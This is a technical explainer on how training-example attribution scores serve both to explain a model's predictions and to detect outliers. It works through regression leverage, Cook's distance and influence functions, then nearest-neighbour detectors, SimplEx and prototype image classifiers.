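# Explaining predictions by training examples and detecting outliers with the same scores

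## The calculation shared by example-based explanation and outlier detection

An example-based explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction points to specific items in the data the model learned from. For instance, a classifier that labels a photograph of a mole as malignant might also show the few training photographs most relevant to that label, so that a doctor can judge whether the comparison is sensible. Outlier detection is the search for data that do not fit with the rest, such as a photograph of something other than skin or a training photograph labeled with the wrong diagnosis.

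Example-based explanation and outlier detection have largely separate literatures. They overlap because explaining a prediction by examples requires scoring how much each training item matters to it, and those scores contain much of the information needed to detect outliers. *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection* (Chong, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) proposed image classifiers designed to do both. They explain a prediction by its similarity to real training images and use the same similarity scores to identify outliers. Statisticians had worked out a version of this overlap about four decades earlier for linear regression, where every quantity has an exact formula and a data set of five points is enough to show both the overlap and the trouble it causes.

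### Terms, and five data points

A training example is an input from the training data together with its label, the answer the model should give. A query is the input whose prediction someone wants to explain. Take five training examples with inputs x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and labels y = 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, and let the model be a straight line.

The line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts to make the total loss small, and a large neural network has billions of them. The loss on one example measures how badly the model predicts that example's label. Least-squares regression uses the squared residual as its loss, where the residual is the label minus the model's prediction. For the five points, the line with the smallest total loss is 1.68 + 0.28x.

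An example's gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss on it changes as the parameters change. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and it describes the curvature of that loss around the best fit. The weaker the curvature in a given direction, the further a single example can move the parameters in that direction. The feature vector is the list of numbers the model uses to represent an input. For a straight line, it is the pair (1, x). In a neural network, it is usually the output of an inner layer and contains hundreds or thousands of numbers.

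In least squares, the gradient for an example is −2 times its residual times its feature vector, and the Hessian depends only on the feature vectors.

The first four points lie exactly on the line y = x, but the fifth does not. The fitted line has a slope of 0.28 and doesn't describe the first four points, or anything else, very well. In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg warned that a least-squares fit may reflect the peculiarities of a few cases more accurately than it reflects the overall relationship.

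### Two kinds of outlier, two kinds of score

The word "outlier" can refer to a novel input or an atypical training example. A novel input arrives after training, has no label yet, and is unlike the training data. The concern is that the training data doesn't support the model's prediction for it. An atypical training example is already in the data but doesn't fit the pattern of the rest, because it is mislabelled, ambiguous, or rare but correct. The concern is how it has affected the model.

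Distance alone does not show whether a point will distort a fitted model. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) give an example in which the line fitted to a cloud of points has a slope of 1.96. Adding a point whose x and y values are each ordinary, but whose y is wrong for its x, lowers the slope to 1.69. If the added point is instead far out on both axes but on the same line as the cloud, the slope is 2.00. Checking each coordinate separately would miss the first point, which changes the slope more.

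The fifth point of the running example is both remote and off the pattern. Somebody may have typed 4 instead of 10, or the true relationship may level off after x = 4, with this as the only observation that shows it. We can't determine which from the five points alone.

Attribution scores measure how much one training example matters to one query, and they come in two kinds. A similarity score measures how alike two inputs are to the model, and can ignore their labels. An influence score estimates how the model's output would change if a training example were removed or given a different weight. It has to account for labels, because the damage done by a wrong label is part of what it measures.

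Now put all the scores in one table, with a row for each training example and a column for each query. Sort a column, and the entries at the top are the explanation of that query's prediction. If the scores are similarities and even the best entry in the column is weak, then nothing in the training data resembles the query, which suggests a novel input. Let the training examples serve as queries too, and the table acquires a diagonal where each example has a score for itself. On an influence table a large diagonal entry means that the model does well on the example only because the example was there to learn from, and that the rest of the data would have led to a different answer. That suggests an atypical training example. (On a table of, say, cosine similarities the diagonal is useless for this, because everything is perfectly similar to itself.)

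Researchers commonly measure how well a score detects outliers with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random normal case, with ties counting half. A perfect detector therefore has an AUROC of 1, while random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

### The hat matrix and leverage

For least squares the first such table is nearly half a century old at least. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, described a square table that turns the observed labels into the fitted values; they credit the name to the statistician John Tukey, and it comes from the hat that statisticians write over y to mark a fitted value. Each entry is the weight that one training label has in one fitted value. For a straight line, the weight connecting inputs u and v is

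$$h(u,v)=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(u-\bar x)(v-\bar x)}{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^2}$$

where n is the number of training examples and x̄ the mean of their inputs. Here n is 5, the mean is 4 and the sum in the denominator is 50. With more than one input variable the formula becomes $h(u,v)=u^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}v$, where u and v are feature vectors and X stacks the training feature vectors as rows. The matrix in the middle is, up to a factor of two, the inverse of the Hessian.

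For the query x = 3, the weights on the five labels are 0.26, 0.24, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.08. Multiplying each label by its weight and adding the results gives 2.52, the line's prediction, so the prediction is a weighted sum over training examples. The weights behave something like similarities, in that they depend only on the inputs and, for this query, the distant point at x = 10 gets the smallest. In an example from the Carnegie Mellon notes, a regression of Bigfoot sightings on the same inputs would have the same hat matrix.

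Each diagonal entry is the leverage of a training example, which is the weight of its own label in its own fitted value. The point at x = 10 has leverage 1/5 + 36/50 = 0.92, so raising its label by 1 raises the line at x = 10 by 0.92. The other four points have leverages between 0.20 and 0.38.

No training example can have a leverage above 1. Hoaglin and Welsch show this from the fact that each diagonal entry of the matrix, which is an example's leverage, equals the sum of the squares of all entries in its row. That sum includes the leverage's own square, so the leverage is at least as large as its square, which is possible only between 0 and 1. The leverages add up to p, the number of parameters, so their average over n examples is p/n. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest as a rule of thumb that any leverage over 2p/n deserves attention. With two parameters and five points, the threshold is 0.8,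 and the fifth point exceeds it.

The fitted line passes close to a high-leverage point more or less regardless of its label, so the residual there tends to be small even when the label is wrong. If the noise in the labels has variance σ², the residual at a point with leverage h has variance σ²(1 − h).

| x | y | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.96 | −0.96 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
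| 2 | 2 | 2.24 | −0.24 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.52 | +0.48 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.80 | +1.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.48 | −0.48 | 0.92 | 17.25 |

The point with the largest residual is x = 4, which is a normal point. The outlier has a larger residual than one normal point, ties with another, and has a smaller residual than the other two. On this tiny problem, residual size therefore has an AUROC of 0.375 as an outlier detector, while leverage has an AUROC of 1.

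Leverage alone can flag a harmless point because it doesn't depend on the label. If the fifth label had been 10, all five points would lie on one line and the fifth would do no harm, but its leverage would still be 0.92. Hoaglin and Welsch therefore insist on looking at both the residual and the leverage. In their example, they regressed the strength of ten wooden beams on specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 6 has the largest raw residual, 0.450, but a leverage of only 0.148. Beam 4 has a modest residual of −0.167 but the highest leverage, 0.604, because its combination of specific gravity and moisture content is unusual, though neither value is extreme on its own. Removing beam 4 changes each coefficient by roughly one standard error or a little more, while removing beam 6 changes them only about a quarter as much.

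### Removing a point

The direct way to measure how much a training example matters is to retrain the model without it. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) defines leave-one-out influence as the loss on a query after training without the example, minus the loss after training with it. It traces the idea to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), though Cook had already introduced a deletion-based measure in 1977. Scoring all n examples in a training set this way requires training n + 1 models, one on the full set and one with each example left out.

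Least squares has a shortcut. Write $e_i$ for the residual of training example i and $h_i$ for its leverage, both taken from the ordinary fit to all the data. Removing the example changes the prediction at a query z by exactly

$$\hat y_{-i}(z)-\hat y(z)=-\,h(z,x_i)\,\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}$$

Influence is the product of two factors in this formula. The fraction is the residual that the example would have against a line fitted without it. For the fifth point this is −0.48/0.08 = −6, which agrees with a direct check: the other four points alone predict 10 at x = 10, where the label is 4. The factor $h(z,x_i)$ is a similarity-like weight that sets how much of this residual carries over to the query. Both factors come from the ordinary fit, so finding the influence of every point takes no more computation than a single least-squares fit, as *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear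 Models* (2014) points out.

The table below gives the scores for the five points. Each entry is the change in the prediction for the column's query when the row's training example is removed.

| Removed example | Query x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | +0.59 | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.31 | −0.25 |
| x = 2 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| x = 3 | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
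| x = 4 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| x = 10 | −0.96 | −0.24 | +0.48 | +1.20 | +5.52 |

In the column for x = 3, the most influential training example is the one at x = 10, which is seven units away and further from the query than any other. The training example at x = 3 has the same input as the query but ranks fourth out of five. An explanation by similarity would instead put x = 3 first and x = 10 last. The small residual of −0.48 does not indicate that x = 10 would have the most influence.

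I don't think the influence explanation is wrong, and a statistician wouldn't either, because removing the point at x = 10 changes the prediction at x = 3 from 2.52 to the correct answer, 3.00. The explanation identifies the source of the error for someone asking why the model is off at x = 3, but it gives an irrelevant example to someone who wanted a comparable case. If the same outlier is returned for many queries, the explanations also stop distinguishing between queries, a problem that recurs in neural networks.

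Even here, the outlier ranks only third in the column for x = 2. The lines fitted with and without the fifth point cross at about x = 2.33, so the outlier would have no influence on a query there. An influence score therefore depends on both the training example and the query, and a single column can make a very damaging example look harmless.

The diagonal is more reliable for finding the outlier at x = 10. Each diagonal entry is an example's self-influence, which is how much the model's loss on that example rises when it is left out of training. Leaving out the point at x = 10 raises the squared loss on it from 0.23 to 36. The next largest rise, for the point at x = 1, is about 1.5.

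Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, condensed the effect of a deletion on the entire fit into one number per training example. His distance measures how far the estimated coefficients move, relative to the uncertainty in them, and it simplifies to

$$D_i=\frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}$$

where $t_i$ is the studentized residual, the residual divided by its own estimated standard error. That division takes care of the leverage effect on the residual: at x = 10 the expected residual is small, so −0.48 becomes −1.73, the largest of the five in size. It still isn't a number to alarm anyone. The second factor, 0.92/0.08 = 11.5, is what lifts the distance to 17.25. Cook read the distance on the scale of a confidence region for the coefficients, and wanted each deletion to stay well inside something like the 10 percent region. Deleting the fifth point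 moves the estimate to about the edge of the 98 percent region.

Cook acknowledged that points can have the same distance for different reasons. He listed four hypothetical points with equal distances, whose studentized residuals were 1, 1.732, 3 and 5.196 and whose leverages were 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. An analyst could reject the last two as outliers in the label, but the first two have unremarkable residuals, so the analyst would have to examine their inputs to learn why they matter. Cook advised printing the residual, leverage ratio and distance side by side.

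Cook's distance combines a point's residual and leverage, so it can identify a point that neither identifies alone. In a well-known data set that relates American employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables, 1956 has the largest studentized residual and 1962 has the highest leverage. The largest Cook's distance belongs to 1951, which ranks second or lower on every other measure. Cook notes that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

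He also proved that when the change in a prediction is divided by that prediction's standard error, the scaled change from deleting a training example is largest at the example's own input. The largest scaled entry in each column of the score table is therefore on the diagonal. One pass along the diagonal can show that deleting most of the examples, one at a time, would barely matter for any query, even if the queries aren't known in advance.

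All of this assumes that outliers come one at a time. Suppose the data contain the point (10, 4) twice. Deleting one copy changes the prediction at x = 3 by only 0.02, because the other copy keeps the line almost where it was. Deleting both changes it by 0.50, so a leave-one-out score would miss the pair. The Carnegie Mellon notes mention this weakness for clusters of nearby points but offer no general remedy, since the number of possible groups grows too fast with the size of the dataset to try them all.

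A high score doesn't justify deleting a point either. Points with extreme x values usually carry the most information about the slope. Deleting the fifth point reduces the sum of squared distances from the mean of x from 50 to 5, and so makes the variance of the estimated slope ten times as large for the same noise in the labels. If the label at x = 10 happens to be right, deleting the point discards the best evidence about the slope. Hoaglin and Welsch say that nobody can make such decisions automatically, and they treat the scores as clues to follow up.

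### The derivative behind influence functions

The term "influence function" comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, described it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. One changes an observation's weight by a tiny amount, rather than removing the observation, and measures how fast the estimate changes.

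In least squares, if training example i has weight w in the total loss, then w = 1 gives the ordinary fit and w = 0 deletes the example. At w = 1, the prediction at query z changes with w at the rate $h(z,x_i)\,e_i$. Extrapolating linearly to w = 0 gives an estimated change of $-h(z,x_i)\,e_i$. The exact change is this estimate divided by $1-h_i$.

The omission causes little error for most points, but the error grows with leverage. The estimate is 80 percent of the true change at leverage 0.2 and 8 percent at leverage 0.92. For the query x = 3, the derivative gives +0.25, +0.06, −0.11, −0.24 and +0.04 for the five points, while the true changes are +0.40, +0.08, −0.14, −0.30 and +0.48. The derivative therefore ranks the fifth point as the least influential, although it is the most influential.

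The derivative at full weight misses most of the change because the prediction is very far from linear in the fifth point's weight. Halving that weight moves the prediction at x = 3 by less than 0.04. Nearly all of the 0.48 change comes as the weight falls from half to zero, because the line swings up only when the point has almost no weight left.

In regression, the exact effect of deleting a training example takes as little computation as the derivative, so the derivative isn't needed. Influence functions for neural networks use the derivative because there is no exact deletion formula for these models.

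### The same formula at an unseen input

Everything so far concerned atypical training examples. But the weight formula takes any two inputs, and nothing stops anyone from using it on a query that the model has never seen, paired with itself. At x = 20 it gives

$$h(20,20)=\frac15+\frac{(20-4)^2}{50}=5.32$$

A training point's leverage cannot exceed 1. The proof of that limit requires the point's own label to be among those that determine the fit, so the limit does not apply to a new query. The query x = 20 has a score of 5.32, which means that the variance of the prediction there is 5.32 times the variance of the noise in a single label. If x = 20 were added to the training data, its leverage would drop to 0.84.

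The weights for this query are −0.76, −0.44, −0.12, 0.20 and 2.12. A straight line extrapolates, so its weights grow in magnitude as the query moves away from the training data. The query's novelty therefore appears in its score with itself, which equals the sum of the squares of the five weights. With a similarity that fades with distance, a novel query would have small weights instead. Anyone who builds a detector has to know which way its score behaves.

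Cook's distance links the two kinds of outlier more closely. If we fit the line to the first four points only and treat x = 10 as a new query, its leverage is 1/4 + 7.5²/5 = 11.5. This equals the ratio $h_i/(1-h_i)$ for the fifth point in the full data, and the equality holds in general. So Cook's distance multiplies a measure of how surprising a training example's label is by a measure of how novel its input would be to a model trained without it.

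The two problems also interfere, because one remote training example, possibly a typing error, can make the region beyond it look much more familiar. For the line fitted to four points, x = 20 scores 61.5. Adding the point at x = 10 to the training data lowers that score to 5.32, less than a tenth of its previous value.

Leverage also fails to detect gaps in the training data. A query at x = 7 is three units from its nearest training example, while the first four training points are spaced one unit apart. The query has a leverage of 0.38, the same as the training point at x = 1, because the formula measures distance from the mean of the data, not from individual examples. The distance to the nearest training example would reveal the gap.

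## Nearest neighbours in a network's internal features

For the straight line, the distance between two examples is the difference between two numbers. Pixel values are a poor way to measure the distance between images, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes almost all of them but leaves the subject the same. The usual remedy is to compare feature vectors, since a network trained to label images tends to give similar feature vectors to images of the same class.

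The simplest example-based explanation method runs every training example through the trained network once and stores its feature vector from a chosen layer. For each query, the method computes the query's feature vector at the same layer, measures its distance to every stored vector, and shows the closest few training examples as the explanation. If even those are much farther away than a normal input's nearest neighbours, the query is probably novel. The method does not require retraining the network.

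The choice of layer changes the explanation. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, retrieved neighbours at different layers of ResNet18, a standard image classifier. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the earliest layers returned images with similar colours but little shared structure. Middle layers returned cars with similar hoods and headlights. At the deepest layers, some retrieved images looked quite unlike the query and shared only general vehicle traits, such as wheels.

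### Counting labels at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, avoided choosing a layer by using all of them. For each layer, their method finds the k training examples whose feature vectors are closest to the query's and collects their labels. It then takes each possible label j in turn and counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label:

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\left|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\right|$$

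Here l is the number of layers and $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of neighbours' labels at layer λ. A high count means the training data gives little support for label j.

To judge whether a count is high, the method needs a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. It computes the same count for each calibration example, using that example's given label. The score for label j is the fraction of calibration counts at least as large as the query's count. The method predicts the label with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility.

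Suppose a network that classifies handwritten digits has two layers and k is 4. The query's neighbours have the labels 3, 3, 8 and 5 at the first layer and 3, 3, 3 and 8 at the second. Ten calibration examples have counts of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

| Candidate label | Neighbours with another label | Calibration counts at least as large | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |
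| 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 0.0 |

The prediction is 3, with a credibility of 0.3. Most of the neighbours are labelled 3, but seven of the ten calibration examples had stronger support for their labels. Papernot and McDaniel also define a confidence value, which is 1 minus the second-highest score and is 0.9 here. So the query looks much more like a 3 than like any other digit, but it is not a typical 3.

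If a query comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its true label will score 0.1 or less at most about a tenth of the time. Rejecting predictions with a credibility of 0.1 or less should therefore reject at most about a tenth of these queries.

Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 calibration examples for both MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers). When they gave the MNIST model images of letters, credibility averaged 6 percent, while the network's own output probabilities averaged 33 percent. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the averages were 9 and 31 percent. When they gave the SVHN model photographs of animals and vehicles, the averages were 15 and 52 percent.

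Those averages alone don't show which score is the better detector, because a lower score on novel inputs helps only if normal inputs don't get low scores too. Credibility also varies widely on ordinary SVHN test images, while the network's probabilities for them are almost always above 0.8.

The same calculation can find wrong labels. Papernot and McDaniel searched the two test sets of digits for images where the method gave high credibility to a label other than the recorded one. The images they show include a 4 recorded as a 9 and a 5 recorded as a 1, along with some ambiguous ones.

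Credibility is calculated from the neighbours' labels, without regard to their distance from the query. A query that resembles nothing in the training data still has 75 nearest neighbours at each layer, and if those neighbours happen to share a label, its credibility will be high.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) use the distance and ignore the labels. They take feature vectors from the layer just before the output, scale each to length 1, and sort the training examples by their distance from the query. The novelty score is the distance to the k-th nearest example. They set the threshold so that 95 percent of normal inputs pass, which requires no examples of novel inputs.

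Setting k above 1 keeps a single remote training example from making the region around it look familiar. In the five-point data, a query at x = 11 is only 1 unit from the suspicious point at x = 10, the same as the usual spacing among the other four points. Its second-nearest neighbour is 7 units away, so k = 2 would flag it. If the data contained the suspicious point twice, k would have to be 3 to flag the query.

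Scaling the feature vectors proved essential. Normal images tend to have longer vectors than novel ones, so the unscaled distance between two normal images can be large. When Sun and colleagues ran a test without scaling on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, nearly all novel images passed as normal.

They mainly compared the neighbour method with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query is from the nearest class average, relative to how much the training data varies in that direction. With a single class, its square equals the leverage from the previous section up to constants, so it can also miss gaps in the training data. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an average of 29 percent of novel images passed as normal under the neighbour method and 38 percent under Mahalanobis distance, across five sets of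 novel images. Mahalanobis distance had the lower error on three of the sets but did very badly on the other two, which made its average worse.

The training method also affected the results. With ordinary training on ImageNet, 55 percent of novel images passed under the neighbour method. When Sun and colleagues used contrastive training, which pulls feature vectors of the same class together, 38 percent passed.

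Detection and explanation need different neighbours from the sorted list. For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues set k to 1,000, and the thousandth-closest image is too far down the list to show a user as an explanation. They also found that a random 1 percent of the training set, with k reduced to 10, worked almost as well, as the detector missed 39 percent of novel images instead of 38. A detector can therefore discard 99 percent of the examples with little loss of accuracy, but this would usually remove the closest match, which an explanation needs.

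### How neighbour detectors rank now

More recent results favour Mahalanobis distance. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) built a hard test from 655 images in ImageNet's validation set. Each image is both mislabelled and novel, because it has one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels but shows something outside all of those classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray.

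The comparison covered 21 detectors on eight networks. The error rate was the share of novel images accepted as normal when the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of normal images. The k-th-neighbour method ranked between 17th and 19th by error rate on every network, with rates from 75 to 92 percent. Its AUROC rank varied more, from ninth on one network to last on another. No detector did well, and the lowest error rate for any pairing of detector and network was 64 percent.

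Mahalanobis++ (2025), which scales feature vectors to length 1 before computing Mahalanobis distance, had a lower error rate than the neighbour method on all eight networks. The neighbour method depends on the same scaling, so part of the advantage reported in 2022 may have come from the scaling and not from the neighbours. *MahaVar* (2026), which adds a term to Mahalanobis++, reports the best results to date on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet under a standard benchmark protocol.

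Neighbour methods can still be useful when the distribution of the data is unknown. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) notes that they assume very little about how feature vectors are distributed, and that Mahalanobis-type scores can fail when their assumptions are wrong. For text, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) found that, on some datasets, neighbour distance recognised questions outside a system's subject area about as accurately as the paper's own methods.

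The most important result for explanation in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* is that a simpler score detected novelty with a lower error rate than the neighbour method on all eight networks. The score is the cosine similarity between a query and the average feature vector of a class. That average is not an image, so it can't be shown to a person the way the real images used by the neighbour method can.

### Rebuilding a query from several examples

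A list of neighbours doesn't show how much each one accounts for. SimplEx, which Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, assigns each example a weight. The user picks a set of reference examples, called the corpus, and SimplEx searches for the mixture of their feature vectors that comes closest to the query's feature vector h:

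$$r(h)=\min_{w}\left\|h-\sum_c w_c h_c\right\|,\qquad w_c\ge 0,\quad \sum_c w_c=1$$

The weights $w_c$ are the explanation. The remaining error r(h) is the corpus residual, and a large residual indicates that no mixture of the reference examples can reproduce the query.

SimplEx requires the network's last step before it converts scores to probabilities to be linear, so that the same weights also apply to the output. In the five-point example, x = 7 is half of 4 plus half of 10. The line predicts 2.80 at x = 4 and 4.48 at x = 10. Their average is 3.64, which is also the line's prediction at x = 7.

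The weights may not be unique, however. One third of 1 plus two thirds of 10 also makes 7, and gives the same prediction with a different explanation. The residual also can't detect a gap between reference examples, because any point in the gap has a residual of zero.

| Query | Leverage | Distance to nearest example | Distance to second nearest | Corpus residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2.5 (normal) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
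| x = 7 (in the gap) | 0.38 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| x = 11 (beside the suspicious point) | 1.18 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| x = 20 (far outside) | 5.32 | 10 | 16 | 10 |

Crabbé and colleagues tested how closely the mixtures reproduce real feature vectors, using a corpus of 100 patients for a model of prostate cancer mortality and 1,000 images for MNIST. In both cases, about five examples were enough for a close match. Averaging the nearest neighbours gave a less accurate match, and adding more neighbours eventually made it worse because the extra ones were irrelevant.

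They then mixed 100 American patients with 100 British patients and ranked them by their residual against an American corpus. The model had been trained only on American patients, and the British patients were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. The residual identified British patients more reliably than the error from averaging neighbours did. It didn't separate the groups completely, since some American patients resemble British ones.

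The choice of corpus can change what a doctor concludes. In one case, the model misclassified a British patient. It had correctly classified the similar patients from the American corpus, which made the prediction look sound, but it had also misclassified the patient with the most weight in the British corpus.

### Neighbours that took no part in the prediction

The British corpus also illustrates the main objection to these explanations. Its patients weren't in the training data, so they can't have contributed to the model's prediction. Even when the retrieved examples do come from the training set, the network computes its output from its parameters, without looking up those examples. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) therefore treats similarity and influence methods separately.

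Similar examples can fail to share the reasons for a prediction, for example when the distance depends on features that the output ignores. Suppose a network represents each image by two numbers and labels it "cat" if the first is positive and "dog" otherwise. A query at (0.1, 5) gets the label "cat", but its nearest neighbour could be at (−0.1, 5), which gets the label "dog". The two are close mainly because they agree on the second number, which doesn't affect the label.

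The neighbour may also have had little effect on training. In the five-point data, for example, the example at x = 3 has less influence on the prediction there than the most distant example does.

Papernot and McDaniel describe an ImageNet classifier that labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest neighbours among training images with that label showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. Skin colour, the ball and the players' posture could each have explained the label, and the neighbours didn't show which did. Cropping out the ball gave better evidence, as it changed the label to "racket".

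Crabbé and colleagues object that it isn't clear how to combine influence scores to recover the prediction. SimplEx weights can be combined to approximately recover the model's output, so they accurately describe where the query lies among the reference examples, but they don't explain why the network put it there.

Another reply is to use the neighbours to make the prediction. Dong and colleagues take feature vectors from one layer of a trained network, find the k nearest training examples, and predict their most common label. With k = 10, each neighbour contributes a tenth of the vote, and the ten images alone determine the prediction once the feature vectors are fixed. On CIFAR-10, this was about as accurate as the original network with features from layer 16 or 19, but much less accurate with features from layer 15. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors also predicts from neighbours, and it was 90.9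 percent accurate on SVHN, compared with 90.6 percent for the network alone.

This answers the objection for the neighbour classifier but not for the original network. Dong and colleagues describe their method as "emulating" the network's predictions. Classifiers with similar accuracy can still give different answers. With error rates of 9.1 and 9.4 percent on SVHN, these two could disagree on as many as 18.5 percent of the images. The feature vectors also depend on the whole training set, so the vote doesn't show how removing one of the ten images and retraining would affect the prediction.

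The reply therefore works if the neighbour classifier replaces the network, because the examples then explain the predictions people receive. If the original network stays in use, the examples explain a different classifier's predictions, and are least informative on inputs where the two classifiers disagree. Prototype networks avoid having two classifiers by building the comparison with examples into the network and training both together.

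## Prototype networks that predict, explain and flag outliers

The kernel support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s, computes every prediction from comparisons with training examples. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, its output for a query x is

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x)+b$$

where K is a similarity score, $y_i$ is the label of training example i, $\alpha_i$ is a weight of zero or more that training sets, and b is a constant. The sign of the output gives the class.

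Suppose only three photographs of moles have weights above zero. Two are malignant (+1), with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and similarities to the query of 0.9 and 0.4. The other is benign (−1), with a weight of 1.0 and a similarity of 0.3. If b is 0, the output is 0.72 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.62, so the prediction is malignant, and each term is one photograph's contribution. If all three similarities were 0.05, the output would be 0.015. The prediction would still be malignant, and a user would have to look at the similarities to see that nothing in the training data resembled the query.

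Support vector machines scale poorly to large training sets because training compares examples in pairs, and 80,000 images form about 3.2 billion pairs. Chong and colleagues keep the weighted sum but compare each query with only a small set of prototypes, which are real training images. They use a neural network to compute the similarities.

They start with a teacher, an ordinary image classifier that somebody has already trained. The student has the same kind of encoder (the layers that turn an image into features), but comparisons with prototypes replace the teacher's final layers. The student's score for a class is

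$$y=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,z_k+b$$

where $z_k$ comes from the comparison with prototype k and $w_k$ is that prototype's learned weight for the class. A weight can be negative, so resemblance to a kitchen can count against the label "bedroom".

The prototypes therefore help determine the prediction, unlike retrieved neighbours. As with the neighbour classifier, they explain the predictions people receive only if the student replaces the teacher, and they don't show how retraining without one of them would change a prediction.

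The student displays prototypes in order of similarity, which can differ from the order of their contributions. For example, a prototype with similarity 0.9 and weight 0.2 contributes 0.18 to the score, but it is listed above one with similarity 0.6 and weight 1.5, which contributes 0.90.

### Three ways to compare two images

An image encoder produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image. Here, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 7 by 7 grid. Chong and colleagues tested three kinds of "head", their term for the layers that compare the query's grid with a prototype's.

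Head I averages each grid into a single feature vector and takes the cosine similarity of the two averages. Head II compares the grids region by region and then averages the results. Version II-A compares each region of the query with the region at the same position in the prototype, while version II-B compares it with the prototype region that matches it best.

A simplified example shows the difference. Assume that different objects have feature vectors at right angles, so that their cosine similarity is 0.

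| Query, compared with the prototype | Head I | Head II-A | Head II-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two objects, but left and right swapped | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Same single object throughout, but a pen stroke fills a quarter of the regions | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Head II-A treats the swapped scene as completely different. Head I barely registers the pen stroke, because averaging dilutes it before the comparison.

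Head III adds attention, which turns the region-by-region similarities into weights that sum to 1, so well-matched regions count for more in the comparison. Another small layer with its own parameters then combines the features. Version III-A matches regions by position, III-B uses the best match, and III-C also computes separate attention weights for the prototype.

Head II-B doesn't satisfy the mathematical conditions for a kernel because taking a maximum can destroy positive definiteness, which support vector machines require. A neural network can train without this property, but its similarities no longer correspond to true distances.

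### Choosing prototypes while the network trains

Some earlier prototype networks learned their prototypes as vectors and used a decoder to turn them into pictures. Chong and colleagues trained one of these networks, ProtoDNN, on LSUN, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of scene. The decoded pictures resembled no training image, and accuracy was only 54.2 percent. Using real images as prototypes removes the need for a decoder, but somebody has to choose the images.

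One option is to learn an importance weight for each training image and keep the images with the highest weights. For the 80,000 LSUN training images, the 80,000 weights would take little memory compared with the encoder's millions of parameters. Computation is the larger problem, because training can adjust an image's weight only if the image is used in the calculation. The encoder would therefore have to process all 80,000 images repeatedly as its own parameters changed.

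Chong and colleagues fix the number of prototypes at K and learn only K importance weights. They used ten prototypes per class for LSUN, so K was 100. Training begins with randomly chosen prototypes, the same number for each class. At every step, the network makes both a normal prediction and a masked one that leaves out the 30 prototypes with the lowest importance weights. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), random training images from the same classes replace those 30 prototypes. The rejected images go back into the training data, and the importance weights for the new prototypes are reset.

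The training loss has four terms:

- the usual classification loss on the true labels;
- a loss for disagreeing with the teacher's class probabilities;
- a loss for any disagreement between the masked prediction and the class that the student predicts with all its prototypes;
- a term, with a tenth of the weight of the others, that pulls images towards prototypes of their own class and pushes them away from the rest.

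The third term trains the importance weights. If masking a prototype changes many predictions, the loss rises and training increases that prototype's weight. Chong and colleagues compare the masked prediction with the student's prediction, not the true label, because they want to discard prototypes whose removal barely changes the student's predictions.

For Head I, the fourth term adds the squared distance between an image and a prototype if their classes match, or one divided by the squared distance if they differ. Feature vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.2. Such a pair adds 0.2 if the classes match and 5 if they don't, so the term penalizes similar pairs much more when their classes differ.

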